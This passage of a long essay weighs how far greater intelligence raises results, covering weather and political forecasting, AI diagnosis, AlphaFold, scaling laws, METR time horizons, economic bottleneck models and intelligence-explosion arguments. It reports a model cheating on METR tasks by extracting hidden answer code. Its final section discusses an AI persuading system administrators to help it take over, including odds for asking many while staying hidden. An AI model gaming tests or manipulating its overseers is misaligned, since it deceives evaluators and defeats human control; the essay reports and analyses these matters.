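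In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is probably also a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because small errors grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of a thunderstorm can double within hours, while one in the position of a large weather system takes days. If halving the initial error adds a day and a half to the forecast range, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, even perfect measurement would add only three days.

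In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. Good forecasts then reached about ten days, and conventional forecasts had been improving by roughly a day per decade. AI forecasts have since moved somewhat closer to the limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from 39 years of weather records, beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2025 the company reported that a newer model predicted the paths of tropical cyclones five days ahead as accurately as a leading conventional system did three and a half days ahead.

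The two-week limit may be wrong. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took past forecasts by GraphCast and searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would have made the forecasts more accurate. With these changes, the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. But Vonich and Hakim found the changes by using records of the weather that followed, which a forecaster can't do. The same changes helped a different AI model much less, so they must partly have been cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that this other model didn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors that Lorenz thought sets the limit. AI models may therefore be a poor way to test the limit.

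Weather is a fairly good example for Yarvin's argument. If the usual estimate of the limit on forecasting is right, the best forecasts are already most of the way there, and getting closer depends heavily on better measurements.

### Can AI predict politics better than people can?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much the same is true of politics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that few real-world tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform people. They think many other tasks have a high irreducible error and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They add that it isn't clear how much allowance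 to make for minor human failings such as overconfidence.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Let p be the best probability anyone could give on the available information. Someone who forecasts f will on average score

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

If an event's true probability is 90%, a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.09, and someone who says 80% has an average of 0.10. The 0.09 is irreducible, and the extra 0.01 comes from saying 80% instead of 90%.

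But nobody knows p. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 on the ForecastBench test, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. These scores alone don't show how much of the superforecasters' error was irreducible. If 0.08 was, they were almost perfect, but if only 0.04 was, they could still halve their error.

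A more practical test is whether AI overtakes the best people. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, which are AI programs that search for news and then estimate probabilities. The bots don't have access to the professionals' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of each team's forecasts. It then divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, and the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given the correct outcome on a single question where the professionals gave it 80%.

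| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' forecast if the professionals said 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap between the teams was far too small to show that either was better. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

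Adding more bots made the team worse. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in the summer, far behind the ten best. Feynman originally told the story of the Emperor's nose to make the similar point that averaging guesses from people who haven't seen the nose is no way to find out its length.

AI has also started to win open forecasting contests. In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on about 50 questions each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. That September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that a bot had won, the first AI to do so. But luck matters a lot over 50 questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares these contests to exhibition matches, even though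 he works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

ForecastBench gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

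Some of the questions also came with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events, so a bot could do well by copying the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest here, but the objection is serious. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the prices, and that none reliably did better.

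### Is a tie a ceiling?

So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held. AI has caught up with teams of professionals on these questions but hasn't clearly passed them. We should expect the tie to last if both sides are close to the irreducible error, but it will soon end if the bots are just passing through the human level, as chess programs did. The bots gained almost 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026 and then only one more by summer, a change too small to show whether they are levelling off.

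Part of the case for a ceiling comes from a 2010 study by Sharad Goel and colleagues, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports and 6% for films. This might mean that there was little left to predict. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, grants that this could be right but leans about 70 to 30 against it. He notes that the percentages are easy to misread because they refer to root mean squared error, a statistical measure.

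To see why, suppose a simple model gives the home team a 60% chance in every match. A better forecaster would need a lot of extra knowledge to reduce the error by only 3%, because that would require separating the matches into one half where the home team's chance is 72% and another where it is 48%.

There are signs that forecasters can beat the prices themselves, too. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That would be unlikely if the prices were close to perfect, although we mostly hear from people whose bets paid off. The bot could also choose which markets to bet on, whereas ForecastBench scores forecasters on questions they didn't choose. The founder didn't think he could do it again, because his bot had already made the easiest profits.

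De Neufville thinks the bots are not near their ceiling, since some of their faults look easy to fix. For example, they can't read some web pages that people can. He used to think AI would struggle because it lacks the judgment people gain from living in the world. He now suspects that people often rely on judgment because they don't have time for a full analysis. Bots have time for one. To answer a single question in the Cup, one bot read election results in Amharic, an Ethiopian language.

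He also mentions that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. This makes a tie hard to interpret, because the professionals may be improving along with the bots. It also makes the prediction ambiguous, because an AI model might count as one of the "simple automated tools" that people may use. If it does, people can always match a better bot by asking it for its forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this, since they compare AI with people who use AI. But then the prediction could hold even if unaided people fell far behind.

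Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence that skill matters a great deal in predicting politics. In tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run in the early 2010s, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the limit on accuracy, even though most of them were educated and interested in world events. Someone who saw only their scores might have concluded that their remaining errors were due to chance.

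The contests also leave out many of the questions people most want answered. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. That test was about a year old by November 2026. People and bots have also been bad at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous list of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI's model solved one in September with its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

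Questions about cause and effect are harder still, because nobody can rerun an election to see what would have happened if the other side had won. The institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can check a causal forecast directly by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and watching the result.

### Diagnosing hard cases

Results in medical diagnosis have been very different from those in forecasting. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which the company's MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, although the physicians could use reference materials. On more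 typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

The AI got 17% of the hard cases wrong, so the irreducible error, meaning the share of cases that were impossible to diagnose from the available information, was at most 17%. The physicians got 64% wrong, so their errors on at least 47% of the cases were avoidable. Someone who knew only the physicians' results could easily have blamed those errors on the difficulty of the cases.

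The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, because a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists. The journal also tends to publish cases that somebody eventually solved convincingly, so the evidence usually contains an answer. Forecasters can't count on that, because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet. That may explain much of the difference between the two results, but the AI still led by 33 points on the emergency cases, which were more ordinary.

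The AI also didn't work by thought alone. Like the Emperor's doctor, it could request measurements, and part of its skill was choosing which ones.

### What AlphaFold worked out

Yudkowsky and Yarvin draw opposite lessons from AlphaFold's success at predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In a passage reprinted on Gray Mirror, Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict these shapes without planet-sized computers. He adds that "one hears less of this after the advent of AlphaFold 2".

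Yarvin replies that AlphaFold only found the tricks evolution uses to fold the proteins in its training data, and "has no clue about any kind of protein not in the set." This goes too far. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict protein shapes that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. It typically placed a protein's backbone to within about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best team was off by 2.8. It also did well on proteins that didn't resemble any with a known shape.

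Yarvin is closer to the truth about how AlphaFold works. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species rather than simulating the movements of atoms. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. AlphaFold can find such pairs and infer which parts of the chain lie close together. It is less accurate when a protein has few known relatives. It also learned from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over five decades.

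But this doesn't support Yarvin's broader claim that our culture has left few patterns to find. Biologists had been trying for decades to predict shapes from the same measurements, yet a great deal of useful information was still there to find. On Noahpinion, Smith suggests that many other subjects may follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that a machine can use but that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. If he is right, some of the error that now looks irreducible, perhaps in economics or politics, comes from patterns that people have missed.

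Yarvin also argues that exact simulation is so demanding that nobody could design molecular machines on a computer and expect them to work without experiments. AlphaFold shows that a program can sometimes predict what molecules will do without simulating them exactly. Protein designers have since used similar methods to invent proteins that don't exist in nature. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues tested designs for proteins meant to stick to five chosen targets, and about 19% of the designs worked. With earlier methods, researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find a few that worked. Better prediction saved many experiments, but the researchers still had to make the proteins to find out which designs worked.

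AlphaFold's predictions also need checking. In its first set for human proteins, only 58% of the amino acids had confident predictions, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found that even some of the most confident ones were wrong in places. AlphaFold 2 also predicts a single shape, though many proteins change shape as they work. And a drug that fits a protein perfectly may still do nothing for the disease, or may harm the patient, and doctors usually discover this only by giving it to people.

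## Do small gains in capability become large gains in results?

AlphaFold made predictions of protein structure far more accurate, but how much patients benefit depends on the other steps needed to develop a medicine. AI in general also involves more than one step. Developers use computing power to make a model more capable, and the model then has to produce something that people value. Each increase in computing power might add less capability than the last, while each gain in capability adds more value, or the reverse.

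Researchers have measured the first step closely. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a scaling law for the average loss. It falls as a power of the computing power, or compute, that developers use in training:

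loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times the compute.

Loss probably also has a floor, since nobody can always guess the next word. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the floor at 1.69. Their formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for their own model, Chinchilla, so only about 13% of its loss was avoidable. Language models thus had little avoidable loss left even before ChatGPT came out, yet they have since gone from writing passable paragraphs to proving theorems. Some of that progress came from other kinds of training, such as rewarding models for correct answers, but loss was still a poor guide to how much more models could do.

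One reason is that a text contains many tokens. Suppose a model's loss falls by 11%, from 2 to 1.78. The probability it typically assigns to the correct token rises only from 13.5% to 16.9%. But the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the better model assigns a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3.6 billion times as high as the worse one does. Few people need a model to reproduce a passage word for word, but much useful work consists of many steps that all have to be right.

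### Long tasks

Suppose an agent (an AI that works through a task by itself) gets each step right with probability p. If its mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the task, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln s ÷ ln p.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps it has an even chance of finishing | Steps it has an 80% chance of finishing |
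|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one, yet each improvement lets the agent finish tasks about ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They agree that returns diminish for a single step. But if employers pay for work by the hour, an agent's value may depend more on the length of the tasks it can finish.

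Their experiment, which happened to use addition, gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They tested seven freely available models of various sizes, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time, so those five would have scored about the same on a test of single sums. But the larger ones kept the total right for many more turns, and the gains from size didn't seem to be shrinking. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes of any one model, which is too few to establish a scaling law.

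Even the best of the seven models was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. The models became less accurate over the conversation, partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the history led them to make more. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by planting wrong totals in the conversation history. The more they planted, the worse the models did on turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer didn't.

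Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in one go. At 80% accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Very large models that answered without reasoning managed six at most. If every step was equally reliable, GPT-5 got 99.99% of steps right and Claude 99.95%, a small difference that let GPT-5 complete sums five times as long.

A pocket calculator can also add 2,176 numbers, so this skill isn't worth much by itself. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long practical projects. Their formula also assumes that every mistake ruins the task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right but notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 ruins the task, so the agent can go as far as one that gets 99.9% of steps right but never checks its work. A small gain in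 accuracy therefore matters much less than the table suggests when mistakes are easy to spot and undo.

Compounding also helps little when one step of a task is much harder than the others. If a project has 100 routine steps, each of which an agent gets right 99.9% of the time, and one decision that it gets right half the time, the project succeeds 45% of the time. Cutting the agent's error rate on the routine steps tenfold raises that to just under 50%. The agent can succeed more than half the time only if it gets the decision right more often.

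### What METR's time horizons measure

To find a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do practical tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success on each task to the time people needed. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If failures came from random slips, GPT-5 would have about an even chance on each run of a task near its horizon, and only about 3% of those tasks would come out the same way all six times. Most failures therefore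 seem to depend on what a particular task requires, and the task's length is only a rough guide to that.

Even so, the horizon has grown very fast. In March 2025 METR found that it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold each year.

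Kinniment and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks to 228, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The results had also become sensitive to how the data were analyzed. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

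In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

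METR says that a horizon of eight hours wouldn't allow AI to automate every job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people nevertheless often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and a computer can score the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to specify. In follow-up work, AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic scoring.

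The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who predicted with Arvind Narayanan that AI wouldn't beat trained people at forecasting politics, welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

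These results suggest that judgment corresponds to the hard decision in the imaginary project above. If so, models could become ten times as reliable at routine steps every year without becoming much more useful on projects that depend on a few good decisions. METR has only begun to measure judgment, though, so the results don't show that AI has stopped improving at it.

### When something else is scarce

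Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested a way to think about such limits in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Economists ask how much a business gains from one more worker or one more machine while everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei thinks we should also ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and look for what limits results when intelligence is plentiful. The limits he lists include the speed at which cells and animals grow, missing data, chaotic systems, laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

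Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for research and seven for trials. Unlimited intelligence that affected only the research would reduce this to seven years. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better research raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same trials would produce five times as many drugs. Intelligence can therefore greatly increase results without speeding up the slowest step, by improving what goes into that step.

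Amodei expects many of these limits to loosen as intelligence finds ways round them. He estimated that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That would be about a tenfold speed-up, far less than the increase in thinking speed if the AI thinks hundreds of times as fast as a person.

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the AI researcher Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu turn the idea into a model of the whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people or machines can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work must happen in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they require. A meal, for example, needs both a recipe and a cook, and Kording and Marinescu point out that nobody knows of a recipe that makes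 food dramatically more enjoyable.

Let P be the output of the physical sector and I the output of the intelligence sector. The economy's total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where τ is the weight on the physical sector. The number ρ determines how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). At zero, the economy needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra intelligence can make up for a lack of physical work.

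With equal weights, an elasticity of one half (so ρ is −1), and P fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to 2I/(1 + I). When I is 1, output is 1. Ten times the intelligence raises output to 1.82, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and no amount raises it past 2. This curve has the same form as x/(x + 14), the one that suits Yarvin's argument best. Here, though, the ceiling exists because the physical sector becomes the bottleneck, not because intelligence runs out of patterns to find, so it would remain even if intelligence could grow for ever.

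The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, however. The table keeps equal weights and P at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 as their baseline for the elasticity between intelligence and physical work. Nobody has measured this elasticity, so they borrowed an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligence input, but much factory labour is physical. The true figure might be 0.9, which would make the ceiling too high to matter, or above 1, which would mean there is no ceiling. They say the model's main use is to reduce a disagreement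 about the future to one about a number that economists could try to measure.

They also cite evidence that returns to intelligence have been modest so far. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computers were improving exponentially. In a Danish study, workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, the saving was 5.4% for people who used AI and 1.4% for the workforce as a whole. These figures fit the model, but we would also expect them if the chatbots of 2024 weren't very capable and few firms had learned to use them. They are weak evidence about the effect of ten or a hundred times as much intelligence.

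### Can intelligence widen the bottleneck?

The calculation holds P fixed, but intelligence might also increase P by designing and running robots. Once intelligence is plentiful, output in the first row of the table is close to its ceiling of 2P, so it grows as fast as the physical sector. American capital grew by about 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate at which the ceiling would double roughly every 20 years. If robots could build factories and more robots fast enough to double the physical sector every year, the ceiling would double every year too.

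Kording and Marinescu doubt that robots will improve nearly as fast as AI. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline has slowed. The price of getting an AI to do a given task, such as writing a text, has halved about every six months. But robots have had poor software for most of that period, and past prices don't show how many more tasks a robot could do with a better mind controlling it. Technology can also move work from one sector to the other, as a video call does when it replaces a visit to the doctor. Kording and Marinescu accept that this would raise the elasticity over time.

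In a July 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith gives other reasons to expect large gains. He argues that machines could raise productivity a great deal without being much smarter than a person, though he thinks Chollet may be right that individual intelligence is close to its limit. He also acknowledges that daily life has barely changed even though AI now outperforms people at many kinds of thinking.

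Artificial minds are easy to copy. The supply of human minds depends on birth rates, but a company can add artificial ones by building data centres. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. Adding minds doesn't always improve results much, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online and had four strong young players to guide them. AI copies may coordinate better than people on a forum, but in Kording and Marinescu's model they still only increase I, so the same ceiling applies.

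Smith's second reason challenges the model more. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small techniques spread among its employees. Smith suggests that a firm could record everything its workers and machines do, then have AI look for improvements and test them one after another. Lagging firms could then catch up with the leaders much faster.

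Kording and Marinescu's formula assumes that a given amount of physical equipment and labour always produces the same physical output. If AI found techniques that let the same factory make twice as much, P would double, and so would the ceiling. But someone would have to try the techniques in a real factory, which takes time and materials, and Smith expects many of the trials to fail.

He also expects gains from the "cloud laws" discussed earlier, regularities too complicated for a person to grasp. His best example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer write like a person, with little success. Language models then learned to do it from examples. If materials or plasmas have similar regularities, AI could make better use of existing equipment. Nobody yet knows how common such regularities are.

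### Using intelligence to make more intelligence

The returns could look very different if AI is used mainly to improve AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chollet disagreed in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", arguing that a mind is only one part of a system that includes its body, tools and culture, so improving the mind alone soon stops helping. He added that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for centuries and has made only steady, linear progress. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, despite a huge increase in the number of physicists.

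Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He objects that most of Chollet's arguments would also rule out things that have already happened. A chimpanzee is part of a larger system too, but that didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. Go players had accumulated knowledge for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. He also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks.

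The example of go is weaker than it looks, because a program can play millions of games on a computer and the rules determine who won, while much of science lacks these advantages. The world economy also grew alongside the population, so its growth doesn't show that better ideas alone can keep progress accelerating.

Chollet also wrote that human brains were never much of a bottleneck in AI research. Yudkowsky replies with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast but have ordinary computers. He guesses that progress would be perhaps 50 times as fast. That is possible only if waiting for computers takes up no more than about 2% of research time today. If the share were 20%, progress would be at most five times as fast. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to reduce the waiting by choosing smaller experiments that finish sooner, but some questions about large models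 may need large experiments.

In a simple model of the argument, AI does all the research, and every doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research it does in a year. The first doubling takes one year. Each further doubling requires more research than the one before, because the easy improvements are made first.

| Work each doubling needs, compared with the last | Years for the first four doublings | Long-run result |
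|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | Ever faster, with no limit on ability within four years |
| 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 | Ever slower, but without a ceiling |

Returns to research diminish in all three rows. In the first, AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving it, so progress accelerates anyway. No real process could follow that row to the end, because computers and energy would run out first. But an intelligence explosion requires only that returns to research not diminish too quickly.

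The philosopher David Thorstad objects that new ideas are getting harder to find. He relies on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen in farming and medicine. Kording and Marinescu cite the same work as evidence that returns to intelligence diminish.

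The history of chips is good evidence that each improvement takes more research than the last, but the increase per doubling was small. Chips went through about 21 doublings in the period Bloom and colleagues studied. If the research needed for a doubling rose 18-fold over that period, each one took only about 15% more work than the one before, far less than the twofold increase at which the simple model stops accelerating. Progress in chips stayed steady rather than speeding up because the number of researchers grew slowly, and better chips didn't turn into more researchers.

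Thorstad has a stronger point about the link from chips to ability. Chess and go programs have needed exponentially more computing power to keep gaining rating points at a steady pace. If doubling compute adds only a little to an AI's skill as a researcher, the loop may fade out even though chips keep improving. It's hard to say how much it adds, because rating points don't measure useful research. Kording and Marinescu themselves note that patents in computers and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, so research into computing may be an exception to the general decline.

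### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Researchers can now look for the start of such a loop directly, but asking staff how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to do it. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

METR then sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at a factor of 1.9, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate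 rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which equal gains in score may not be equal gains in ability.

Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

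Faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that it saw no strong diminishing returns. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described.)

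Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a big assumption, because it requires the next doublings of ability to be about as easy as the last ones. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Designing a useful test of AI, which is part of AI research, is one of the tasks METR found models do poorly.

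In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates the loop through which AI could speed up its own development into three links: how much research labour a more capable AI provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort when compute is fixed, and how much the extra effort improves AI. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first link and somewhat more confident about the third. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks in the second link, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

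Kording and Marinescu's formula shows why both views are still possible. Let I be research labour and P the compute for experiments, fixed at 1, again with equal weights. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, it has made research about 1.8 times as fast. With an elasticity of one half, reaching that speed would take nine times the labour, and unlimited labour would add only another 11% to the pace. With an elasticity of 1, it would take just over three times the labour, and adding more could raise the pace without limit. To tell these cases apart, METR would need to know how much research labour AI has added as well as how much faster research has become.

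## Can a much smarter mind get its way against less intelligent ones?

However quickly AI research speeds up, a superintelligence would at first depend on people for most physical work. Yarvin thinks this would severely limit even an infinite intelligence. On Gray Mirror, he imagines an AI trying to talk a system administrator into helping it take over the world. The administrator ignores any message that seems weird or nonsensical. He also judges messages by how they reach him, trusting an email from his boss more than a line in a log file. Yarvin concludes that the administrator's mind, rather than the AI's, limits what the AI can get him to do. He also thinks people could control any AI, however intelligent, because they own the machines.

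Human speakers face this limit too. Both players in a chess game have to obey the same rules, but Stockfish still beats Magnus Carlsen because it chooses better moves. Even if only five words could sensibly follow each word of a 100-word email, there would be about 10⁷⁰ possible emails to choose from. Yarvin's argument works only if the best of these would achieve little more than the emails clever people already write. His addition analogy also depends on a ceiling just above human performance.

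Checking where a message comes from also gives less protection than it might seem. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received an email about a secret payment and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call in which criminals had used AI to fake all the other participants, including the company's finance chief and several colleagues. The call convinced the employee that the request was real, and the employee transferred about $25 million.

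An AI could also ask many administrators instead of relying on a particular one. If one in 200 would agree to help, an AI that asked 1,000 of them would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. But if one in 100 of those who refused reported the request, the AI would also be reported about ten times. Yarvin's limit therefore matters most for an AI that has to stay hidden.

### Could the cleverest pupil take over a high school?

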